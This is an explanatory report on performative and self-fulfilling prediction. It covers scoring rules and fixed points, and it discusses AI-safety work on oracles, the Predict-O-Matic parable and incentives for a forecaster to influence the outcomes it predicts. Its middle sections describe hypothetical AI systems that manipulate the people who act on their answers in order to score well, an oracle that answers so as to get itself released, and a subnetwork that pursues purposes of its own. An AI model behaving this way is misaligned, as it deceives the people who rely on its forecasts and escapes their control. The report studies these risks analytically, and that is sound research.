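# Whether predictive models trained for accuracy have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions

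## Predictions that change what they predict

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true at least partly because somebody made it. People act on the predictions they hear, so a prediction that a bank will fail, or that a pupil will do well, can help bring about that outcome. A forecast of rain can't be self-fulfilling, because it has no effect on the weather. Sociologists have studied self-fulfilling prophecies since the 1940s. They now matter in machine learning too, because lenders, schools, police forces and drivers rely on predictive models. These are programs that are fitted to data and assign probabilities to outcomes nobody has yet observed. Developers usually train them for accuracy. Whether that gives a model an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions depends on how its forecasts affect the world and how its developers score them.

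The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Merton (1948), who explained it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound and would have survived for years, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. On Merton's definition, the process begins with "a false definition of the situation", which leads to new behaviour that makes the false belief true. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about its return. He also saw that the rumour-monger can point to the collapse as proof that he was right all along.

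King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the earlier definition's condition that the prediction starts out false. They also count cases where the outcome would have happened anyway, as long as the prediction actually caused it. For example, a teacher expects a pupil to succeed and sets harder exercises, which lead the pupil to succeed, although the pupil would have found another motive without the teacher's push.

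A *performative* prediction changes the probability of the outcome it is about. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives "I apologize" and "I promise" as examples, and credits Perdomo and colleagues with bringing the idea to predictive models in 2020. A *self-fulfilling* prediction comes true at least partly because someone made it. A *self-defeating* prediction, which Merton mentioned only in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy", makes its own outcome less likely.

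Self-defeating predictions are common. A navigation app recommends the fastest road out of a concert, the drivers all take it, and it stops being the fastest. Some institutions want this effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts in the United States that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can step in and prove the prediction wrong. In their lending example, by contrast, a model rates a customer as a high risk, the bank charges that customer more interest, and the extra interest makes default more likely. A prediction can therefore promote its outcome and still be inaccurate, because the model's estimate of the risk is now too low.

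A prediction coming true is weak evidence that it caused the outcome. The counterfactual test in Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If a gifted pupil would have done just as well with a teacher who thought them mediocre, the teacher's belief only reflected reality. Rosenthal and Jacobson ran something close to this test in the 1960s, in the Oak School experiment that King and Mertens use as their standard case. The experimenters told teachers that certain pupils had scored well on a test of "intellectual blooming", but had in fact picked those pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils showed larger gains in IQ than the others. For elections, Rochberg's RAND Corporation paper *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967) cited a review that had found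 no evidence that polls and early returns had a large net effect on results, but some evidence of several small effects. Because predictions can influence outcomes to different degrees, a useful description has to say how large the influence is.

### Response functions and fixed points

The standard description uses a *response function* *f*, which gives an event's true probability, *f(p)*, once the forecaster has announced the probability *p*. With more than two outcomes, *p* and *f(p)* are each a list of probabilities that add up to one. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) mostly read *f(p)* as what a well-informed forecaster would believe after making the announcement, but they note that for a trained model it can also be the actual distribution of outcomes.

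If *f* is flat, the announcement makes no difference. The more steeply it rises or falls, the more the forecast matters.

A *fixed point* is a prediction *p* that is still correct once its own effect is counted, so that *f(p)* = *p*, where *f(p)* is the true probability of the event after *p* is announced. Suppose flu warnings make people in a town more careful. The chance of an outbreak is 80 per cent if the health office announces a risk of zero, and it falls by six percentage points for every ten points in the announced figure, so *f(p)* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Announcing 80 per cent would lower the true chance to 32 per cent, but announcing 50 per cent would make it exactly 50 per cent. The office can therefore publish an accurate forecast even though stronger warnings make an outbreak less likely.

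Such a point always exists when *f* is continuous. With two outcomes, *f*(0) cannot be below 0 and *f*(1) cannot be above 1, so the curve of *f* must meet the diagonal line *f(p)* = *p* at some point from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces the idea to 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon. Where *f* jumps, there may be no correct forecast, as in the 2025 paper's stylised Covid-19 example. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large wave exceeds one half, distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing the wave always comes. Any forecast above one half then makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is correct.

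There can also be several fixed points, and Merton's bank supplies the example. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that prints an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run on a certain bank, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If *p* is the printed chance of a run, the true chance is

*f(p)* = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The second term is the gap between the printed figure and the true chance of a run. It is zero when any of the three brackets is zero, so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At every other value the newspaper is wrong. If it prints 30 per cent, the true chance is 24.6 per cent; if it prints 80 per cent, the true chance is 82.1 per cent. Even if it prints 0 per cent, the true chance is 8.1 per cent, and if it prints 100 per cent, the true chance is 94.6 per cent. Three fixed points are possible because readers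 amplify changes in the forecast over part of the range. Near 0.6, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by about 1.2 points. If readers damped every change in the forecast by at least some fixed proportion, there would be only one fixed point.

So the newspaper has three accurate forecasts to choose from, and they describe very different futures for the bank. The equation does not determine which one scores best or which one a regularly retrained model would arrive at.

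A prediction can be a fixed point without being self-fulfilling. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is correct after someone announces it, but the announcement doesn't cause the sunrise. Its response function is flat, so its only fixed point is the probability the event had all along. In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run would be 10 per cent if the newspaper printed no article. Printing a forecast of 10 per cent leaves that chance unchanged. A printed forecast of 90 per cent is just as accurate, but it is accurate because the newspaper printed it. The function *f* alone cannot distinguish the two forecasts, because it covers every possible announcement but not the case where nothing is announced. Some technical papers, including work by Oesterheld and colleagues, use "fixed point" and "self-fulfilling" as synonyms. This report separates them because a model that only reports what would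 have happened anyway raises none of the worries raised by a model whose forecast causes a bank run.

### How forecasters earn their scores

A single outcome cannot prove a probability right or wrong. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 per cent chance may have judged it correctly even if the day stays dry. Statisticians therefore use a *scoring rule*, which assigns a number based on the forecaster's stated probabilities and the outcome. The challenge is to choose a rule that gives her no incentive to misreport her beliefs. McCarthy (1981), in a letter about his 1956 paper, described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he "will tell you his actual subjective probabilities".

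*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) calls a scoring rule *proper* if reporting the true probabilities maximizes the forecaster's expected score. Let *S(p, q)* be the expected score of a report *p* when outcomes follow the probabilities *q*. The rule is proper if *S(q, q)* ≥ *S(p, q)* for every *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if *q* is the only report that achieves this maximum. The distinction matters because a rule that always gives the same score is also proper, but gives the forecaster no incentive to report the true probabilities.

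Two strictly proper rules appear throughout the literature. The *logarithmic rule* awards the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If she gave rain a probability of 80 per cent, she scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, if it stays dry. The *quadratic rule* awards twice the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. For the same forecast that sum is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so she scores 1.6 − 0.68 = 0.92 if it rains and 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28 if it stays dry. The quadratic rule is equivalent to the Brier score, which weather forecasters know well.

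The table shows the average scores for four reported chances of rain when the forecaster correctly believes the chance is 80 per cent. The last column uses an intuitive but improper rule, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Reported chance of rain | Logarithmic rule | Quadratic rule | Improper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.526 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 (honest) | −0.500 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
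| 0.9 | −0.545 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The forecaster does best by claiming to be certain under the improper rule, and by reporting what she believes under the other two. The quadratic rule deducts the same amount for a ten-point error in either direction, while the logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence more heavily, with an infinite penalty if she assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

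Large language models are also trained with the logarithmic rule. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, this loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, so minimising the loss maximises the score. A model that gave a probability of 0.8 to the token that came next has a loss of 0.22.

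The guarantee that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, which is easy to forget in weather forecasting. Boeken and colleagues observe that most work on scoring rules takes this for granted, and that McCarthy's 1956 paper stated it explicitly as assumption (iv), that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence what happens. The assumption is built into the definition of a proper rule, which compares different reports *p* against one fixed set of true probabilities *q*. When the forecast is performative, *q* is *f(p)*, and the forecaster's average score becomes *S(p, f(p))*. Changing the report now also changes the true probabilities, so the inequality that guarantees honesty no longer applies.

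### Past records and later outcomes

Whether a model's predictions can affect the outcomes it is scored on depends largely on when those outcomes happened. A developer who trains a model on past records scores it against events that are already over. The model's prediction can't change the next word of an old newspaper article, so for that round of training the response function is flat, and under the logarithmic rule the model gets its best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. The same is true when a bank fits a model to its records of old loans.

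Suppose that, before the newspaper printed any forecasts, 30 per cent of banks like the one in the example suffered runs. A model trained on those records learns to predict 30 per cent, and no single figure fits the records better. The newspaper prints the forecast, readers respond as the function above describes, and runs now occur in 24.6 per cent of cases. The model was right about its data, but its deployment changed the conditions the data described. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat this shift as the defining feature of performative prediction. If the newspaper then scores the model on what happened after publication, the score depends partly on how the forecast affected readers.

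In a mixed case, the newspaper might collect the outcomes that followed its forecasts and use them a year later to train a new model. The new model's outputs can't change those records, so McCarthy's assumption holds during training. But the records already include the effects of the old model's forecasts, so a new model that fits them accurately will carry those effects into its own forecasts.

A forecast can also score well by changing what gets recorded, even if the events themselves stay the same. King and Mertens describe this in predictive policing, where software marks out districts where it expects a high crime rate. The police send extra patrols there, which record offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. If the crime rate is a count of arrests and police reports, it rises and the prediction comes out right, even though people in the district may behave exactly as before.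 For a model trained on such figures, *f* has to describe what ends up in the records, because training scores predictions only against those records.

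## The argument that accuracy is indifferent to how it is achieved

The newspaper that prints the chance of a bank run would be accurate if it printed either 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Both forecasts earn the same average score, 0.82 under the quadratic rule and −0.325 under the logarithmic rule. Anyone who saw only the scores could not tell whether the newspaper had described a fairly safe bank or helped to ruin it. The argument that accuracy is indifferent to how a model achieves it generalises from cases like this and has four premises.

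1. The training objective (the quantity that training tries to increase) scores only the match between prediction and outcome.
2. A model can reach a match by fitting its prediction to the outcome or by moving the outcome towards its prediction.
3. The objective does not mark the second route down.
4. Optimisation uses whatever routes to a higher score are within its reach.

If all four hold, a model learns to make performative predictions that raise its score under the same conditions as any other accurate predictions. A weather model comes to rely on air pressure because pressure helps it score well and training can find the connection. A model whose readers react to its forecasts would come to rely on those reactions for the same two reasons, even if nobody designed it to manipulate people.

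A bakery could bake exactly as many loaves each morning as its model forecasts, then score the model by comparing the forecast with the number sold. If a hundred customers want a loaf and the model predicts ten, the bakery sells ten and the model's error is zero. The error would also be zero if the model predicted no loaves, or if it correctly predicted demand for a hundred, so the score doesn't favor the correct estimate of demand.

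### From oracles to the Predict-O-Matic

Researchers came to this problem while looking for a safe way to use very capable AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the *oracle*, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this design presents considerable challenges. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pointed out that even a perfectly confined oracle would affect the world through its answers. Its deliberately worst-case model assumes that the oracle maximises reward, that release brings the highest reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. The oracle therefore gives such an answer.

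An oracle of that kind has a goal besides accuracy. The accuracy argument applies even without such a goal, and Armstrong and O'Rourke came close to making it when they discussed which questions are safe to ask. If an oracle predicts that a stock will rise, investors may bid up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it, because it is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

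In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) described a harsher version, in which a question-answering system predicts that a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the system enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system then gets full reward for an accurate answer. Everitt and colleagues drew such situations as graphs with arrows from causes to effects. In ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, the correct labels come from elsewhere, so no arrow runs from the system's answer to the state of the world. In the stock case, the incentive is the path of arrows from the system's answer to the state of the world, and from there to the reward.

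Later in 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski turned the worry into a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a forecasting system whose makers set it up to maximise accuracy and which ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, an essay that looks for the story's problems in actual forecasting, lists four things that go wrong:

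- People act on the system's answers. Stocks rise when it says they will rise and fall when it says they will fall, and many people vote on the strength of its predictions.
- The system may push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. The narrator keeps thinking of the boot stamping on a human face in Orwell's *1984*, which would need no politics or spite behind it because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".
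- Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can push the other way. A trader who can change events profits by betting on something unlikely and then making it happen. The story's examples run from assassination to flooding the streets with jelly beans.
- Part of the system's own network turns out to think strategically. It supplies useful information, so the learning algorithm keeps it, and it sometimes bends the outputs for purposes of its own. The errors this causes cost less than the information is worth.

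The four premises explain the answers that shape events. They lead to the boot only if predictable outcomes also earn better scores, which depends on the mathematics of scoring rules. The market traders satisfy the premises too, but a market pays them for being right where the current price is wrong, so they profit from outcomes that the market did not expect. The strategic network is a different kind of problem because it gives up some accuracy for another purpose. An objective that scores only accuracy would penalize this, but the behaviour survives because training cannot separate it from the useful things the network does.

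The essay's real cases fit the argument less closely than its story does. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an almost untraceable firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. The price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the betting site PredictIt, and Kid Rock soon said he would take a "hard look" at running. A political scientist who followed the affair thought the pollsters mainly wanted to troll the press and only secondarily to move the market, and the firm denied that it was set up to move markets. The episode is decent evidence that a published number can move a market and perhaps influence a candidate, but weak evidence that a scoring system drove anyone to publish one.

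### Three meanings of "incentivised"

The claim that accuracy gives a model an incentive to influence outcomes can mean three things. An objective *rewards* influence when predictions that change the outcome get higher scores than predictions that don't. This depends on the scoring rule and the world, and it holds whether or not anyone has trained a model. Training *selects for* influence when it favours certain models because of the scores they get by changing outcomes. A trained model *seeks* influence when it chooses its outputs for their effect on the outcome.

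An objective may reward influence on outcomes even when training does not select for it. For example, a developer might fit a model to old records, publish its forecasts and score them, but never use the scores to change or replace the model.

Suppose a newspaper chain operates in twenty towns, each with a bank and readers like those in the earlier example. It runs a different forecasting program in each town, and after a few years it installs the best-scoring program everywhere. A program that always prints 60 per cent is accurate and averages 0.52 under the quadratic rule, while one that always prints 90 per cent is just as accurate but averages 0.82. The chain therefore keeps the second program, and bank runs become more common in its towns. This is selection for influence, even though the winning program may be a single line of code that contains nothing about readers and so has no goal.

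A model might also try to influence outcomes even if training never selected for doing so. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) notes that the text used to train language models probably contains people reasoning about the future while allowing for the effects of their own predictions. A model could learn this way of reasoning and apply it to its own forecasts, even though its predictions had no effect on the text it was trained on.

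Premises 1 to 3 concern only what the objective rewards. They establish that a model can score higher by changing outcomes, but Premise 4 is about what models do, and it follows only if there is also selection or seeking. Selection means that training compares models or outputs by scores that include their effects, as the newspaper chain does. Seeking means that the trained model makes the comparison itself. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that performative prediction could occur in this second way, if a model searches among possible predictions and picks one by its expected score, whether its developers designed the search or the model learned it.

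Some papers switch between these meanings without saying so. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes first write that judging oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable. They then observe that historical training data contain no cases where the oracle's prediction affected the outcome, so it is unclear how a trained oracle would behave once its predictions do. These statements can both be true because the first is about reward and the second is about what the model seeks.

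Everitt and colleagues state this step explicitly as an assumption. They call the utility of a trained system "a kind of fiction", since a deployed system with frozen parameters receives no further reward, but they expect it to act as if it were still maximising the reward it had in training. This is a reasonable way to predict behaviour, provided that those predictions turn out to be accurate. But the same reasoning also leads them to expect that a system trained on independently produced labels will go on acting as if its answers had no effect, even after deployment, when they may well have one.

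### Indifference and preference

An objective that rewards accuracy however it is achieved gives a model no special drive to manipulate anyone. A model that optimises its score will not move the outcome if doing so would lower the score. If two forecasts score equally well, as 10 and 90 per cent do for the bank, the objective does not determine which one the model gives, and the choice may depend on an accident such as where training started. A model with a preference for influence would keep moving outcomes even when this made it less accurate. The strategic network in Demski's story does this, and so might Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle, which gains more from release than from any correct answer.

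A process can be indifferent to how accuracy is achieved and still strongly favour one way of achieving it. The newspaper chain had no interest in bank runs, but it ended up spreading the program that caused them, because the scores at 60 and 90 per cent differed.

The objective also does not penalise self-fulfilling predictions. A doctor may realise that a bleak prognosis will come true partly because the family will give up on treatment once they hear it. She has reasons to choose her words carefully, but a score for prognostic accuracy would not reflect them. Critics may later find little to object to, since, as King and Mertens remark, true predictions are hard to fault.

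Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that readers would refuse to bring about a predicted outcome they dislike. First, most people may prefer stock prices to rise, but each investor who reads that they will fall is still better off selling. Second, if people do act only on forecasts of futures they approve of, a model searching for predictable outcomes has an incentive to find ones that look good to them. People are poor judges of complicated futures, so their approval is a weak safeguard.

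How much harm an indifferent model does therefore depends mostly on how it is used. A model that forecasts bread sales can leave some customers without bread, but a model with the same objective could bring down a sound company if investors everywhere consulted it.

### What influence needs in order to pay

Influence can raise a model's score only if three conditions all hold. The first is that there is a causal path from the output to the outcome, which means that the response function *f* is not flat. Richer outputs often give a model more ways to affect the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases an answer may choose the phrasing that makes the answer come true, which a model limited to a single number cannot do.

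For a forecast's influence to improve the model's score, someone must also score the outcome that the forecast changed. A forecast of a bank run might push down house prices in the town, but if the newspaper scores only forecasts of runs, the effect on house prices doesn't improve the model's score.

Finally, the process that shapes or chooses the output has to take into account the output's effect on the outcome. Suppose the newspaper has been printing 60 per cent and is considering 70. It could calculate how a forecast of 70 per cent would have scored on the outcomes that followed its forecasts of 60. Under the quadratic rule, the average score would be 0.50, compared with 0.52 for the forecast it printed, so it should stay at 60. Alternatively, it could print 70 per cent for a while and score that forecast on the outcomes that follow. The higher forecast frightens more depositors, the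 true chance of a run rises to 71.8 per cent, and the average score rises to 0.59, so it should switch. Both tests use the same scoring rule, but only the second includes the new forecast's effect on the bank. Much ordinary gradient training, which adjusts a model in small steps to fit recorded outcomes, resembles the first test.

The table applies the three conditions to some familiar cases.

| Case | Can the output move the outcome? | Does anyone score that outcome? | Does the process credit the change? |
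|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | No | Yes | There is no change to credit |
| Published election forecast | Yes, to a disputed extent | Yes | Only if it compares forecasts with their effects included |
| Language model in training on a fixed text | No | Yes | There is no change to credit |
| The same model after release | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |

A weather model's forecasts do not affect the weather, so the model cannot improve its score by influencing the outcome, even if developers score it every day, and whatever training method they use.

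Election forecasts can affect the result through turnout, donations and the decisions of officials. Days before the 2016 vote, James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that assuming she would win had influenced his decision to tell them. It is not known how much of this assumption came from published forecasts, and the review of older research that Rochberg cited found only small effects of polls and early returns. Election forecasts are scored against the result. Credit is the condition most likely to fail, because a modeller who fits a model to past elections and then publishes its forecast never compares the effects of publishing different figures. A firm that kept whichever method had done best after publication would make that comparison, but it would learn very slowly because elections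 are rare.

A language model in training also has no causal path from its predictions to the outcomes, because the text it predicts has already been written. After release, people read the model's answers and act on them, so its predictions can affect what happens, but by then developers have usually stopped scoring them against outcomes. Both conditions can hold if developers train a model further on outcomes that its own answers helped to bring about. A weaker version arises when the training text contains the effects of a close predecessor. Hubinger and colleagues describe this case as something similar to self-reference.

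### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 is true of few finished products. Chatbot companies usually follow pretraining with *fine-tuning*, further training that often rewards answers human raters prefer, and Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether the result still counts as a predictive model. When a developer adds other rewards, the premise applies only to the part of the objective that scores accuracy. This narrows the argument but doesn't make such models safer, because rewarding a model for people's reactions rewards it for affecting people. The relevant evidence would come from experiments that compare training methods.

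A critic of premise 2 can say that its two routes to accuracy are really one. When a forecast affects its outcome, there is no fixed outcome for the forecaster to match, and even a scrupulous pollster has to allow for the effect of publication in order to be right. An older paper on election polls, quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, partly answers this objection by showing that there is always at least one forecast that the election will confirm and that leaves the winner unchanged. Other forecasts may also come true if published, but defeat the candidate who would otherwise have won. The two routes therefore differ, although, as with the bank, telling them apart requires a baseline, which is the outcome with no forecast.

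Armstrong and O'Rourke use that baseline to define a class of questions. They call a question *top answer preserving* if the answer that would score best when the oracle stays silent also scores best when people hear it. For these questions, the distinction between fitting and moving hardly matters, because both lead to the same answer. Premise 2 matters for the remaining questions. Proposals to ask about a world in which nobody reads the prediction are a test of whether developers can use the baseline in practice.

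Accuracy scores do penalise some kinds of influence, which is a problem for premise 3. In the summer of 2014, one projection put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody took further action. It served as a "call to arms" that helped set off the international response, and the actual total was far lower. Scored as an unconditional forecast, the projection did very badly. Yet *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want this sort of prediction, one that prevents what it describes. An accuracy score penalises influence that moves the outcome away from the forecast, even when the result is welcome, but not influence that moves it closer.

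Premise 3 therefore holds in a narrower form. A given match between prediction and outcome gets the same score however it came about. Whether the score also favours some self-fulfilling predictions over honest ones has to be worked out from the mathematics of expected scores. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives practical examples from medicine, where a prediction changes which patients receive treatment. Developers could also replace the objective with one that discourages influence, which is the aim of *Joint Scoring Rules*.

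Premise 4 has the most serious problem, and an author who once defended a version of it has explained why. *Predictors as Agents* imagined two colleagues at an AI lab, Alice and Bob, who distrust each other. Bob asks a predictive model what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him, but if it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The post argued that a powerful predictor would output whichever prediction would score best, and so would behave like an agent with goals.

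The author later added a note withdrawing the argument. Suppose the model gives one self-confirming prediction, A, a probability of 70 per cent and another, B, 30 per cent. If it draws its predictions in those proportions and people act on them, A comes true 70 per cent of the time. The model then trains on outcomes that match the probabilities it already assigned, so training leaves them unchanged. Even if B is much easier to predict in detail, training only improves the model's description of A. The probabilities may drift, and the author expects simpler predictions to end up with more weight, but this happens because the learning method can represent them more easily, not because they score better.

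The withdrawal is convincing for the process it describes, in which a model trains to match the outcomes that follow its own outputs. It does not apply to the newspaper chain, which compares whole programs by their scores, or to a trained model that works out the consequences of each possible answer before giving one. "Optimisation" in premise 4 is too broad, since some procedures reward accuracy gained by influencing the outcome and others do not. Experiments on specific training methods and studies of feedback loops can show which do.

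Training on historical data does not determine whether a model would carry out such a search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model's predictions never influenced the text it learned from, so training gave it no incentive to take its influence into account. But the text also contained no cases where a prediction should have influenced the world and failed to, so training gave it no incentive to ignore its influence either. Defenders of a "dualist" view reply that a predictor can model the world well while treating its own output as separate from that world. The most direct way to check this reply is to test what trained models do when their answers have consequences.

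## What accuracy scores reward when a prediction moves its outcome

Equally accurate forecasts can earn different scores, as the newspaper's forecasts of 60 and 90 per cent did. Premise 3 of the accuracy argument, that the objective does not penalize a prediction for moving its outcome, is true but leaves out the extra score a prediction earns by making its outcome easier to predict. This bonus follows from the definition of a strictly proper scoring rule, so no such rule removes it altogether. It is often large enough that the best-scoring forecast is one the forecaster knows to be wrong.

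### Why predictable outcomes score better

All proper scoring rules share one form, by a 2007 theorem of Gneiting and Raftery on which Oesterheld and colleagues build their analysis. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the form is

*S(p, q)* = *G(p)* + *g(p)*(*q* − *p*).

As before, *S(p, q)* is the average score of a report *p* when the true probability is *q*. *G(p)* is the average score of an honest forecaster, who reports *p* when the true probability is *p*, and *g(p)* is the slope of *G* at *p*. In words, a forecaster's average score is what an honest forecaster would get with the same report, plus the slope times *q − p*, the true probability minus the reported one.

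The theorem also requires *G* to be convex, meaning its graph sags like a hanging chain. If the report *p* is fixed and the true probability *q* varies, the average score is a mix of two fixed numbers, the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't, so its graph against *q* is a straight line. The line meets the curve *G* at *q* = *p*, where the report is honest. Since the rule is proper, an honest report does at least as well as *p* at every other *q*, so the line never rises above the curve. The same holds for every *p*, and a curve that stays on or above all its tangent lines is convex.

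For the quadratic rule, *G(p)* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 1 at either end and 0.5 in the middle. For the logarithmic rule, *G(p)* = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is 0 at either end and about −0.69 in the middle.

At a fixed point the true probability equals the reported one, so the correction is zero and the score is *G(p)*. Because *G* is strictly convex, it has no peak between its ends, so if a response function has three fixed points, the middle one never scores best. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points scores worse than at least one of them.

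In ordinary forecasting, honest forecasters also score higher when outcomes are more predictable, but this does no harm because their forecasts don't affect the outcomes. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who honestly announces a 10 per cent chance of rain every morning averages a score of 0.82. In a town where it rains on half of all days, an equally honest forecaster who announces 50 per cent averages 0.5. The scores differ because the climates differ. A forecaster whose announcements could change the climate would score better by making rain almost certain or almost impossible.

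The quadratic and logarithmic rules treat the two outcomes alike, so the fixed point furthest from 50 per cent scores best. Other strictly proper rules favour one outcome. If *G(p)* = *p*², the honest score rises with *p*, so the fixed point where the event is most likely scores best. If *G(p)* = (1 − *p*)², the honest score falls with *p*, so the fixed point where the event is least likely scores best. Of the newspaper's three accurate forecasts, 90 per cent scores best under the first rule and 10 per cent under the second. A developer who wants to avoid bank runs could choose the second rule, but would then have to decide which outcome is better for every question the model answers.

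Convexity supports the part of Demski's story in which the Predict-O-Matic pushes the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, but the system can push only towards outcomes that its forecasts can bring about. And the usual scoring rules give a forecaster the same score for a bank that is certain to survive as for one that is certain to fail, so they don't favour bad outcomes over equally predictable good ones.

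### The best forecast for the bank

A *performatively optimal* prediction is the one with the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome counts. For the newspaper, that need not be any of the three accurate forecasts. Under the quadratic rule the average score has a convenient second form:

*S(p, q)* = *G(q)* − 2(*p* − *q*)².

*G(q)* is the score an exact forecast of the true chance would have received, and the other term is the amount deducted when the forecast differs from that chance. The table applies this to seven figures the newspaper might print.

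| Printed chance of a run | True chance | Score of an exact forecast of that chance | Deduction for the error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.629 | 0.006 | 0.623 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

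The report that scores best is 100 per cent. It is wrong by 5.4 percentage points, because some banks survive even this headline, but the error worsens the score by only 0.006. Frightening the extra depositors makes a run more predictable than it was at 90 per cent, which improves the score by 0.078. The two outer fixed points score equally, so a forecaster limited to accurate reports would have no reason to prefer a ruined bank to a fairly safe one, but a forecaster allowed to be slightly inaccurate scores better by making ruin more likely.

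The logarithmic rule changes the figures but not the direction. The forecaster's best report is about 97 per cent, and the true chance is then about 94 per cent. The best report is below 100 per cent because the rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who is certain and wrong.

Someone auditing the newspaper would see little amiss, since it said that runs were certain and runs followed about 19 times out of 20.

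### Why the best report is usually not a fixed point

The problem also appears when the response function is simpler than the bank's and has only one fixed point. Suppose a pollster forecasts the chance that a ballot measure will pass, and every ten points added to the forecast raise the true chance by two points, so that *f(p)* = 0.56 + 0.2*p*. The only accurate forecast is 70 per cent, which has an average score of 0.58 under the quadratic rule.

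If the pollster exaggerates the forecast to 71 per cent, the true chance rises to 70.2 per cent. The result becomes slightly more predictable, which adds about 0.0016 to the score. The forecast is now 0.8 of a point too high, which deducts about 0.0001. A small exaggeration raises the score because the gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the deduction grows with its square. Exaggerating further raises the score until the forecast reaches about 76.7 per cent, where any further gain would be cancelled by the larger deduction. The true chance is then about 71.3 per cent and the average score is about 0.585.

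After reporting 70 per cent, the pollster scores 0.82 if the measure passes and 0.02 if it fails. The difference, 0.80, is the slope *g*(0.7), and it is the pollster's stake in the measure passing. A proper scoring rule rewards accuracy by giving forecasters a stake in what happens, much as a bet gives a bettor a stake in a race. This stake is harmless as long as the forecaster can't influence the outcome.

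The best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, has to satisfy a condition that Oesterheld and colleagues derive by setting the slope of *S(p, f(p))* to zero. For two outcomes it is

(*p* − *f(p)*) *g*′(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) *g(p)*.

The left side is the error in the report multiplied by *g*′(*p*), the curvature of *G*, which determines how severely the rule penalizes small errors. The right side is the forecast's influence, *f*′(*p*), multiplied by the forecaster's stake, *g*(*p*). At a fixed point the error is zero, so the right side must also be zero. This means that either small changes in the forecast have no effect on the outcome, or the forecaster has no stake in it. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the stake is zero only at 50 per cent.

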